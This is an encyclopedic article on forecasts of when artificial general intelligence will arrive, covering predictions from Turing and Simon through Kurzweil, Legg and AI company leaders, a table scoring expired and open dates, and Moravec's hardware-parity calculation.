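# Predictions of When AGI Will Arrive: Their Record Since 1990, Kurzweil's 2029, and How Particular Years Caught On

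## What an AGI date prediction is, and the failed dates before 1990

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do the range of cognitive work a human can. There is no agreed test for it, but people have predicted dates for something like it since 1950, before anyone used the name. The forecasters have included mathematicians, AI researchers, futurists and, more recently, the heads of companies that build AI systems. Their forecasts, known in the field as timeline predictions, give a year, a range of years or a set of probabilities for the arrival of AGI.

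Some of these years have become focal dates, which people adopt, or argue for and against, largely because others already do. One is 2029, the year the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil has long given for human-level AI. Focal dates have circulated especially among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and among rationalists, the community around the online forum LessWrong. The rationalist community overlaps with AI safety research and effective altruism.

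Kurzweil gives a later year, 2045, for the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast or too deep to foresee. The British mathematician I. J. Good had already described the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". AGI might set off such a process at once, after decades or never, so a date for AGI is not a date for the singularity.

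### What the dates are dates for

Mark Gubrud coined the term AGI in a 1997 paper to describe systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can stand in for people wherever an operation needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. The book defined AGI more loosely, as a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, recounts this history and adds that people now often use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI.

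Recent definitions of AGI use different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI systems against a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and counts a score of 100 per cent as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper states that the score does not directly predict how much work machines will take over. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

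A forecaster with one consistent picture of the future can therefore give very different years. She might say 2025 for a machine that passes a short conversation test, 2035 for one that does most cognitive work, and 2090 for the automation of every job. The last date depends on more than what machines can do, because employers also have to buy them, install them and reorganise around them. In a single survey, AI researchers' median dates for machines outperforming people at every task and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart.

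Alan Turing did much the same, giving two very different dates within two years. In his imitation game, now called the Turing test, a judge converses by text with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years, or around 2000, a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The second date is more than half a century later, but nothing suggests that Turing had changed his mind about computers. Unrestricted questioning is a much harder test than a five-minute chat.

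Experiments show that whether Turing's forecast came true depends on which test he meant. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute games in which each participant talked with a person and a program at the same time. GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, passed for the human in 73 per cent of games. Turing's five-minute forecast required only 30 per cent, so it had come true by 2025, though late. That threshold was lenient, since even ELIZA, a simple scripted program from the 1960s, came close to it in the same study, fooling participants in 23 per cent of games. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely and let the games run past five minutes, and only one participant mistook the language model for the human. They used the older GPT-4, so the two results do not contradict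 each other.

Claims that AGI is already here have the same problem. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Test scores do not settle the question either. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Aguilera Briones observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that people often use overlapping evidence to defend "already here" and "decades away". Better definitions would not end the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues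 found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still often disagree widely about the date.

### Years, ranges and probabilities

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts any statement about future AI as a prediction if events could prove it false. The form of a date determines how easily events can do so.

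A flat claim such as "AGI by 2000" is the easiest to check, because it is false if 2000 ends without AGI. A range gives the forecaster more room, sometimes far too much. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, told a reporter in 1977 that AGI would take "five to 500 years", so the absence of AGI can't prove him wrong until 2477. Muehlhauser (2016) collected that remark and many of the other early ones in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the funder Open Philanthropy.

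A median date is the year by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. For a group, it is the middle date when the members' dates are listed in order. A forecaster's median is one point on a probability distribution, which gives a probability to each year and to AGI never arriving.

Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 50 per cent by the end of 2040 and 75 per cent by the end of 2060. Her median date is 2040. If 2041 begins without AGI, that should surprise her about as much as a coin landing tails, because she gave that outcome a 50 per cent chance. A colleague who had said AGI would definitely arrive by 2040 would be wrong.

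A missed median is modest evidence against a forecast. If 2040 passes without AGI, a forecast with a 2040 median will have given that outcome a 50 per cent chance, while a sceptic who put only 10 per cent on AGI by then will have given it 90 per cent. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two equally should then favour the sceptic by 90 to 50, or roughly 64 per cent to 36. Ten medians that all passed without AGI would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of ten such misses is 1 in 1,024 if each has a 50 per cent chance. But that calculation assumes the forecasts are independent, and forecasters read one another.

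If AGI has not arrived by 2041, our forecaster has to rule out the years that have passed. Half of her original probability remains, and half of that lies between 2041 and 2060, so her new median is 2060. It has moved back twenty years without any change in her view of the technology. A forecaster who keeps moving her date back is sometimes being evasive, but one who does the arithmetic correctly will also keep moving it back for as long as AGI fails to arrive.

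### The early dates

The best-known early forecasts came from a few people who worked on AI or close to it. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. He also expected machines to handle, "in a visible future", the whole range of problems to which people apply their minds. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

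Simon's most quoted line is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". Later writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser gives 1960. He also notes that Simon went on to say people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving certain unprogrammed problems and dealing with customers face to face. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI at all. That doubt seems only partly justified. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people can have one even where machines can do everything. The context suggests that Simon wasn't predicting mass unemployment, but he still predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, which was false whether that period ended in 1980 or 1985.

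Good made a longer series of predictions. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. The guess was conditional on its happening within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date of the intelligence explosion. In the 1965 paper he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and by 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years. His central guess became sixteen years later between 1962 and 1970, a larger shift than the passing of eight years would explain in most distributions. The 1965 statement claimed only better-than-even odds, so its failure counts against Good in the limited way that a missed median does, though people often list it among the flat failures.

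In 1961, Marvin Minsky, who helped to found the AI laboratory at MIT, cautiously suggested that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he was much bolder, writing that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The length of a generation is not exact, but by any ordinary definition that period had passed by the end of the century.

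Minsky probably never made the most extreme prediction attributed to him. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, which quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". The machine would then educate itself to genius level within months. Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a rebuttal, and decades later still called it made up. His denial alone would be weak evidence, since he had reason to disown an embarrassing forecast. But Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, also said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months and decide to lay plank bridges over crevices,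 when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

### How many people believed them

Muehlhauser concluded that a few prominent scientists made wildly unrealistic forecasts and did not persuade everyone, or even most people. On his account, the field as a whole did not expect thinking machines by about 1980. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy and Minsky argued for optimism to John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, who replied that these were nice bets and asked whether he would live to see them settled. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the field's methods, which Muehlhauser judged largely correct half a century later.

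The best numbers come from a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, who were asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Twenty-seven per cent said within twenty years, 32 per cent said twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent said more than fifty. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022, well after the end of Simon's twenty years and after Good's 1962 guess of 1978. Good's revised date of about 1994 falls within that range.

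Muehlhauser's conclusion is necessarily tentative. Some of the early projects had already disappointed by 1972, so the survey can't show how the same people would have answered in 1960. Shannon is the only early AI scientist he could show was sceptical in print. Most early papers contained no forecast, which is as consistent with unstated doubt as with unstated agreement. The famous quotations are still a poor sample, because people who expect a breakthrough have more reason to write down a date.

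After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The field boomed again in the early 1980s, but the excitement was mostly about expert systems, programs that captured specialists' knowledge in one narrow area, such as configuring computer orders. At a panel discussion in 1984, several senior researchers warned colleagues that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding. A later search for published forecasts found only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men reached their dates by estimating when computers would match the brain's computing power.

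## Dates that individuals have published since 1990

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also relied on the growth of computing power, but he predicted when intelligence greater than ours would be created. In the abstract of Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", which means by 2023. Later in the paper he cited the writer Charles Platt's jibe that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. To avoid ambiguity about when the thirty years began, Vinge named calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

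Later accounts usually repeat only half of Vinge's prediction. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue of failed forecasts, lists him as refuted because his thirty years ran out in 2023. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* says he predicted a new superintelligence by 2030, omitting the early end of his range and the word "surprised". The thirty years have passed, but Vinge offered the range as the more exact statement, and it stays open until the end of 2030. In November 2026, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* concluded that the singularity had not arrived, since human researchers still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. It also reported a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Vinge's prediction still seems possible in the four years left.

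Vinge also described what would happen if his prediction failed. If single neurons compute far more than most people thought, he wrote, the hardware of the time might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Engineers would then be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware growth would start to level off in the early 2000s. Hardware growth did not level off then. Success is harder to recognise, because Vinge allowed for several routes, including people so closely joined to their computers that they count as superhuman. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

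### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel

The philosopher Nick Bostrom outlined a similar case in "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) for expecting superhuman AI "within the first third" of this century, as quoted by the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions. He used estimates of the brain's processing power and of how soon neuroscience could guide the software. That period runs to the end of 2033.

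In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and started LessWrong, calculated that the singularity would arrive in 2021. He assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work. Once machines do the research, each doubling halves the time needed for the next, so the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, then three, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Those four years are the delay between human-level AI and the singularity, so he also needed a date for human-level AI to calculate the year.

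In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself, would take off "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The catalogue lists this under 2010, although his range extended to 2020. The prediction failed by both dates. Yudkowsky has since disowned his early work, and asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or before as the writing of a different person. He is now much better known for warning about AI than for predicting when it will arrive. When someone suggested in 2025 that humanity had five years left, he answered, "Wow, that's a lot of time". Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly collection on LessWrong, includes the remark with a note that he meant it partly as a joke.

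Ben Goertzel, who first used AGI as a book title, attached a condition to his date in a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". The ten years ended in 2016, but the forecast is nearly impossible to score because Goertzel can always say that people didn't try hard enough. In 2024 he said that human-level AGI could plausibly come within three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032. *Life* magazine attributed the same three-to-eight-year interval to Minsky in 1970.

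### Legg's distribution

Shane Legg was one of the few people to publish a probability distribution and revisit it every year. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, written in December 2009, shortly before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg (2009) said that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. His mode, the single most likely year, remained 2025. His mean, the average of all the years weighted by their probability, was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He put a 90 per cent probability on AGI arriving between 2018 and 2036.

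Legg based his prediction on hardware and neuroscience. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 (they did so in 2022) and concluded that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle. For the algorithms, he looked to the brain, which seemed to him to contain a sensible design for AGI, including a system for learning from reward that researchers already partly understood. The cortex was much harder to understand, but he guessed that machine-learning methods would be able to fill its role within about ten years, whether or not neuroscientists had worked out how it functions.

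In the first comment under the post, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, asked how Legg could be 90 per cent sure of an eighteen-year window when other well-informed people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right. He said that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had estimates similar to his, though he conceded that they were probably a biased sample.

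At the end of 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged, now describing it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. A log-normal curve rises quickly and has a long tail of late dates. Its median is the cube root of the mean squared times the mode. If the curve starts at the date of Legg's post, the mean is 16 years later and the mode 13, so the median is 14.9 years later, at the end of 2026. The forecast therefore implied an almost exactly even chance that AGI would exist by now.

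The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions nevertheless lists him as having failed in 2018. The year comes from a 2011 interview in which Legg gave AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, so he expected it not to arrive by 2018. The archive's quotation from Legg does not appear in the interview it cites. A better criticism of the three dates is that they don't fit his own log-normal curve, which reaches 90 per cent at around 2036, fourteen years before the date he gave in the interview.

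*Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (Shakirov, 2016) quotes Legg as also expecting an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years of the 2011 post. He meant one system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. Nobody had built such a system by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm, came fairly close in 2022.

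On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, Legg gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. He traced the belief to about 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so his date is not independent of Kurzweil's. The book persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, making algorithms that could use them highly valuable. He worked out that in the 2020s developers could begin training models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He added that if 2029 came without AGI, he would remind critics that he had given a 50 per cent chance.

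Legg's date has hardly moved in 25 years, but its meaning has become narrower. In an interview, he gave a 50 per cent chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). Full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. If "human level" means full AGI, his date is therefore in the early 2030s.

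### Sceptics with late dates or none

The economist Robin Hanson got his estimate by asking AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At that rate, covering the full distance would take 200 to 400 years. The estimate holds only if the rate stays the same and researchers can judge the distance to a goal nobody has reached.

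The sceptic Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, running to 2050, on 1 January 2018. He has graded them every year since, beginning with Brooks (2019), *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*. He gave 2048 as the date for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. He predicted that a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does would not come in his lifetime, which he defined as before 2050.

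Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, has a mixed record on shorter-term forecasts. He predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his wager with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor marked that correct. But when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would likely emerge within a year, Marcus called this "pure fantasy", as Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Schmidt was right about mathematics, or only a few months early.

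Other sceptical statements are weaker forecasts of AGI than they appear. Shakirov placed Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, at the pessimistic end of the range for saying that "maybe in hundreds of years" there could be a chance of evil killer robots. That is not a date for AGI, because a machine can match people at every task without being evil or a killer. In 2025, Ng did address AGI, describing AI that can do any intellectual task as "still decades away or longer". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, declined at the time of Shakirov's review to predict anything more than five years ahead.

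Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Three thousand days is a little over eight years. LeCun, a prominent sceptic, and Altman, a prominent enthusiast, were therefore giving similar timescales, and they disagreed mainly about whether language models could get there. Andrej Karpathy, who helped to found OpenAI, gave a similar estimate in 2025. He thought the remaining problems were difficult but surmountable, and said "it just feels like a decade to me".

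### Company leaders and their circle since 2023

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible". He extended three trends: growth in computing power, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling", his term for giving models tools and time to think. "Plausible" doesn't specify a probability, but people often cite the essay as a prediction of AGI in 2027. People similarly overstated the scenario *AI 2027* a year later. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, its authors complained that the press had turned their most likely year into a confident forecast.

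Altman said in 2025, "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. The same year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that something more ambitious, AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", was "quite likely" within two to three years, meaning by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic went slightly further and expected "powerful AI systems" in "late 2026 or early 2027", with abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That period has just begun. AI has arguably met that standard in mathematics, but the company's definition also required systems that can interface with the physical world.

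Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. His forecasts need converting into calendar years to be compared. In 2025 he said AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers his forecasts over the next year. In April 2026 he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years. In June he again said three to five years, which by then meant 2029 to 2031. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years, and said he kept moving his timeline closer. That gives late 2028 to late 2029, which is earlier than his June range but still within his 2025 range.

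The headlines about that interview gave a more precise date than he did. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) predicts AGI "as early as 2028" in its title and mentions 2029 only in the text.

In March 2024, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AGI would arrive within five years if it meant a computer able to pass human tests. He said that AGI under other definitions could take longer because scientists disagree about how minds work. In September 2026 he announced that AGI had arrived, without explaining which definition he was using.

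Elon Musk's dates have moved in both directions:

- In July 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years.
- In May 2022 he wrote that he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029.
- In March 2024 he wrote, "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year."
- In 2025 he said digital superintelligence "may happen this year" and, failing that, "next year for sure". He defined it as "smarter than any human at anything".

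The deadline in Musk's 2020 forecast passed in mid-2025. Taylor judged the 2024 forecast mostly false, while noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. The latest deadline is 31 December 2026, and no system is smarter than every human at everything. The forecasts have different targets, so they aren't one prediction that Musk keeps postponing. Still, twice in two years he has named the following year, and the second time he left out the word "probably".

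The shortest forecast is one of nine in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry. It reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The other eight describe checkable events, such as the theft of a leading model's weights or a new dispute rule at Visa. By the report's own count, the 69 past predictions it has graded include 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a respectable record for specific events within a year, but it is little help in judging the AGI prediction. The entry doesn't define AGI, so whoever grades it next autumn will first have to choose a definition.

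Claims that AGI has already come are just as imprecise. In September 2026 Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there." He was more hesitant at the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra, where he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, omits that hesitation. A safer prediction, made by the journalist Kevin Roose in 2025, has more or less come true. He predicted that one or more companies would *claim* to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027.

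### Which dates have expired

The table gives each date as its author worded it, except that relative dates are converted into years. "Judgement" means the forecaster gave an opinion rather than a calculation.

| Who | When | What | For | Ground | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Hardware growth | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | Hardware growth, machines doing research | Expired |
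| Bostrom | 1998 | Superhuman AI | By 2033 | Hardware and neuroscience | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | Self-improving "seed AI" | 2005–2020 | Judgement | Expired |
| Goertzel | 2006 | Singularity, if people "really try" | 2016 | Judgement | Too conditional to score |
| Legg | 2009–2011 | Human-level AGI | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | Hardware and neuroscience | Open, near its median |
| Brooks | 2018 | Robot with a six-year-old's grasp of people | Not before 2050 | Judgement | Open |
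| Musk | 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | By mid-2025 | Judgement | Expired |
| Musk | 2022 | AGI | By 2029 | Judgement | Open |
| Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | 2025 | Judgement | Expired |
| Huang | 2024 | AI that passes human tests | By early 2029 | Judgement | Open |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | AGI "strikingly plausible" | 2027 | Compute and algorithm trends | Too vague to score |
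| Goertzel | 2024 | Human-level AGI | 2027–2032 | Judgement | Open |
| LeCun | 2024 | Human-level AI | "Several years if not a decade" | Judgement | Too vague to score |
| Musk | 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | 2025 or 2026 | Judgement | Expires 31 December |
| Altman | 2025 | AGI, "probably" | By January 2029 | Judgement | Open |
| Amodei | 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027–2028 | Judgement | Open |
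| Ng | 2025 | AI for any intellectual task | "Decades away or longer" | Judgement | Too vague to score |
| Hassabis | 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Recent progress | Open |
| State of AI Report | 2026 | "AGI 2027." | 2027 | None stated with it | No definition to score against |

Every expired date in the table was too early, almost inevitably, because only the shortest dates have had time to expire. A forecast of "not before 2050" can fail only if AGI arrives before then. Tallies of expired dates therefore make optimists look worse than they may turn out to be, and a catalogue of failures alone adds to the effect. Taylor found that most of the predictions made about 2025 had overestimated AI, and warned that people who publish bold near-term forecasts are more likely than others to expect a lot from AI.

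Some deadlines are only weeks away. In 2025 David Patterson gave "zero chance" that the world would fail to reach AGI, which he defined as AI capable of doing all jobs, by the end of 2026. His prediction is clear enough to check, and it is about to be false. In 2016 Shakirov called superhuman AI "reasonably possible" within five to ten years, arguing that neural networks already worked at about human level for the tasks of 70 per cent of the brain and would soon manage the rest. That period also ends in 2026, but the prediction is much harder to judge because it claimed only that superhuman AI was possible.

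The programmer Victor Taelin's prediction shows how much the result can depend on the definition of AGI. In 2024 he offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and he defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. He was wrong, but by November 2026 AI systems had helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Taelin's test now looks easy, and few people would call a theorem prover AGI for passing it.

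### Do company leaders gain from short dates?

Many of the people who predict the earliest dates run companies that need enormous amounts of money. A belief that AGI is three years away helps them raise it and recruit researchers who might otherwise stay in universities. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an article by Benjamin Todd, argued that no amount of intelligence or ability can outweigh "the sheer weight of incentives", so statements by the heads of AI companies are "a weak data point". The commenter's main example was Amodei, who in 2023 had forecast something that "sure sounded a lot like AGI" in two to three years.

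Amodei's August 2023 statement is a weak example for the argument. He said that a model might seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour. He was describing a conversation test, and did not present it as the arrival of a machine that could do every job. A better example is his 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, which Taylor marked false in the relevant sense.

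OpenAI offers more direct evidence that money can affect how people use the term "AGI". Its agreement with Microsoft once made AGI a contractual trigger. When asked in September 2026 whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer had that role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it as one. Altman apparently agreed about the term. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that he called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast days before the launch. A declaration made on those terms is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

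But commercial motive doesn't explain all the early dates. Legg settled on the mid-2020s about nine years before DeepMind was founded, and he has kept roughly the same date since. It seems more likely that the expectation came first, because people who thought AGI was near had a reason to start AI companies that people who thought it was centuries away lacked. Founders' dates could then be early without anyone exaggerating, although founders still wouldn't be a fair sample of informed opinion. Sceptics can have a stake too. LeCun left Meta and founded a company to pursue an alternative to language models, and it benefits if language models reach a limit.

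The other reply to the objection is that leaders' recent forecasts have done comparatively well. Todd reckons they were only slightly too optimistic about the past eighteen months, while most other groups expected too little progress. This would make sense if incentives make leaders' dates a little too early and inside knowledge makes up for much of that. Company heads see unreleased models and decide what their researchers work on next, so over a year or so they are partly predicting their own plans. They have no such advantage in predicting obstacles that nobody has reached yet, which also affect when AGI will arrive.

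Todd's rule of thumb was that whatever leaders expected in six months would take six to eighteen months. Nobody knows whether the same ratio holds over longer periods. If it did, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or late 2028 to late 2035. Karpathy's decade would also end by late 2035.

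## Dates calculated from the growth of computing power

Vinge, Bostrom and Legg all reasoned partly from the growth of computing power, and the calculation behind such dates is simple enough to write out. According to the hardware-parity argument, human-level AI will come about when affordable computers match the brain's estimated computing power. Anyone can rerun the calculation with different numbers, which is its main advantage over an opinion. It has four steps:

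1. Estimate how many operations the brain performs per second.
2. Plot how many operations per second a fixed sum, usually $1,000, has bought in each past year.
3. Extend the line until it reaches the brain's figure.
4. Add time for the software.

Suppose that $1,000 bought 10^9 operations per second in 2000 and that the brain performs 10^16. Computers then have to improve ten-million-fold, which takes about 23 doublings. If their power doubles every year, they reach the brain's figure in 2023. Other assumptions give other years:

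| Doubling time | Brain at 10^13 | Brain at 10^16 | Brain at 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2013 | 2023 | 2033 |
| 18 months | 2020 | 2035 | 2050 |
| 24 months | 2027 | 2046 | 2066 |

Experts' estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of a thousand or more, but a thousandfold error adds only about ten doublings, or ten years if power doubles annually. Changing the doubling time from one year to two adds 23 years to the middle column. Developing the software could add more than either, and it has no curve to extend. If nobody knows how to write the program, the calculation gives only the year when someone could afford to run it.

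### Moravec's two dates

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^13 operations per second and expected a supercomputer to reach that by 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. People mostly remember the 2010 date.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, nerve tissue whose job engineers had already copied. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

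Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. It also assumes very efficient programs that imitate neurons in groups of about a thousand. Moravec conceded that his figure was probably too low to simulate neurons one by one. He checked it against chess. The chips in Deep Blue did the work of a computer with a thirtieth of the power he estimated for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

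By this estimate, the supercomputers of about 2008 would be more than powerful enough. Moravec nevertheless moved his main date to the 2020s, because humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their computers cost about $1,000. Nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person, he wrote, when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Critics have treated the later date as a postponement, which is only partly fair. In 1988 he had already given a date of about 2030 for personal computers, but he had since raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and stopped treating the supercomputer date as important.

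His date also left some room for slower growth. AI programs had about 500 million instructions per second to work with in 1998, so they needed 17 or 18 more doublings. Computers were then doubling in power every 12 months, and at that rate the doublings would have taken until about 2016. At the rate typical of the 1980s, one doubling every 18 months, they would have taken until 2024.

Moravec also thought AI software improved about as fast as researchers got better computers, and that this explained the field's early failures. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near a million instructions per second. Funding had shrunk, more groups shared it, and researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. By Moravec's conversion, that is barely the power of an insect, so Simon and Minsky had hoped for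 human-level thought from hardware a hundred million times too weak. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, and machines began to read print and recognise speech.

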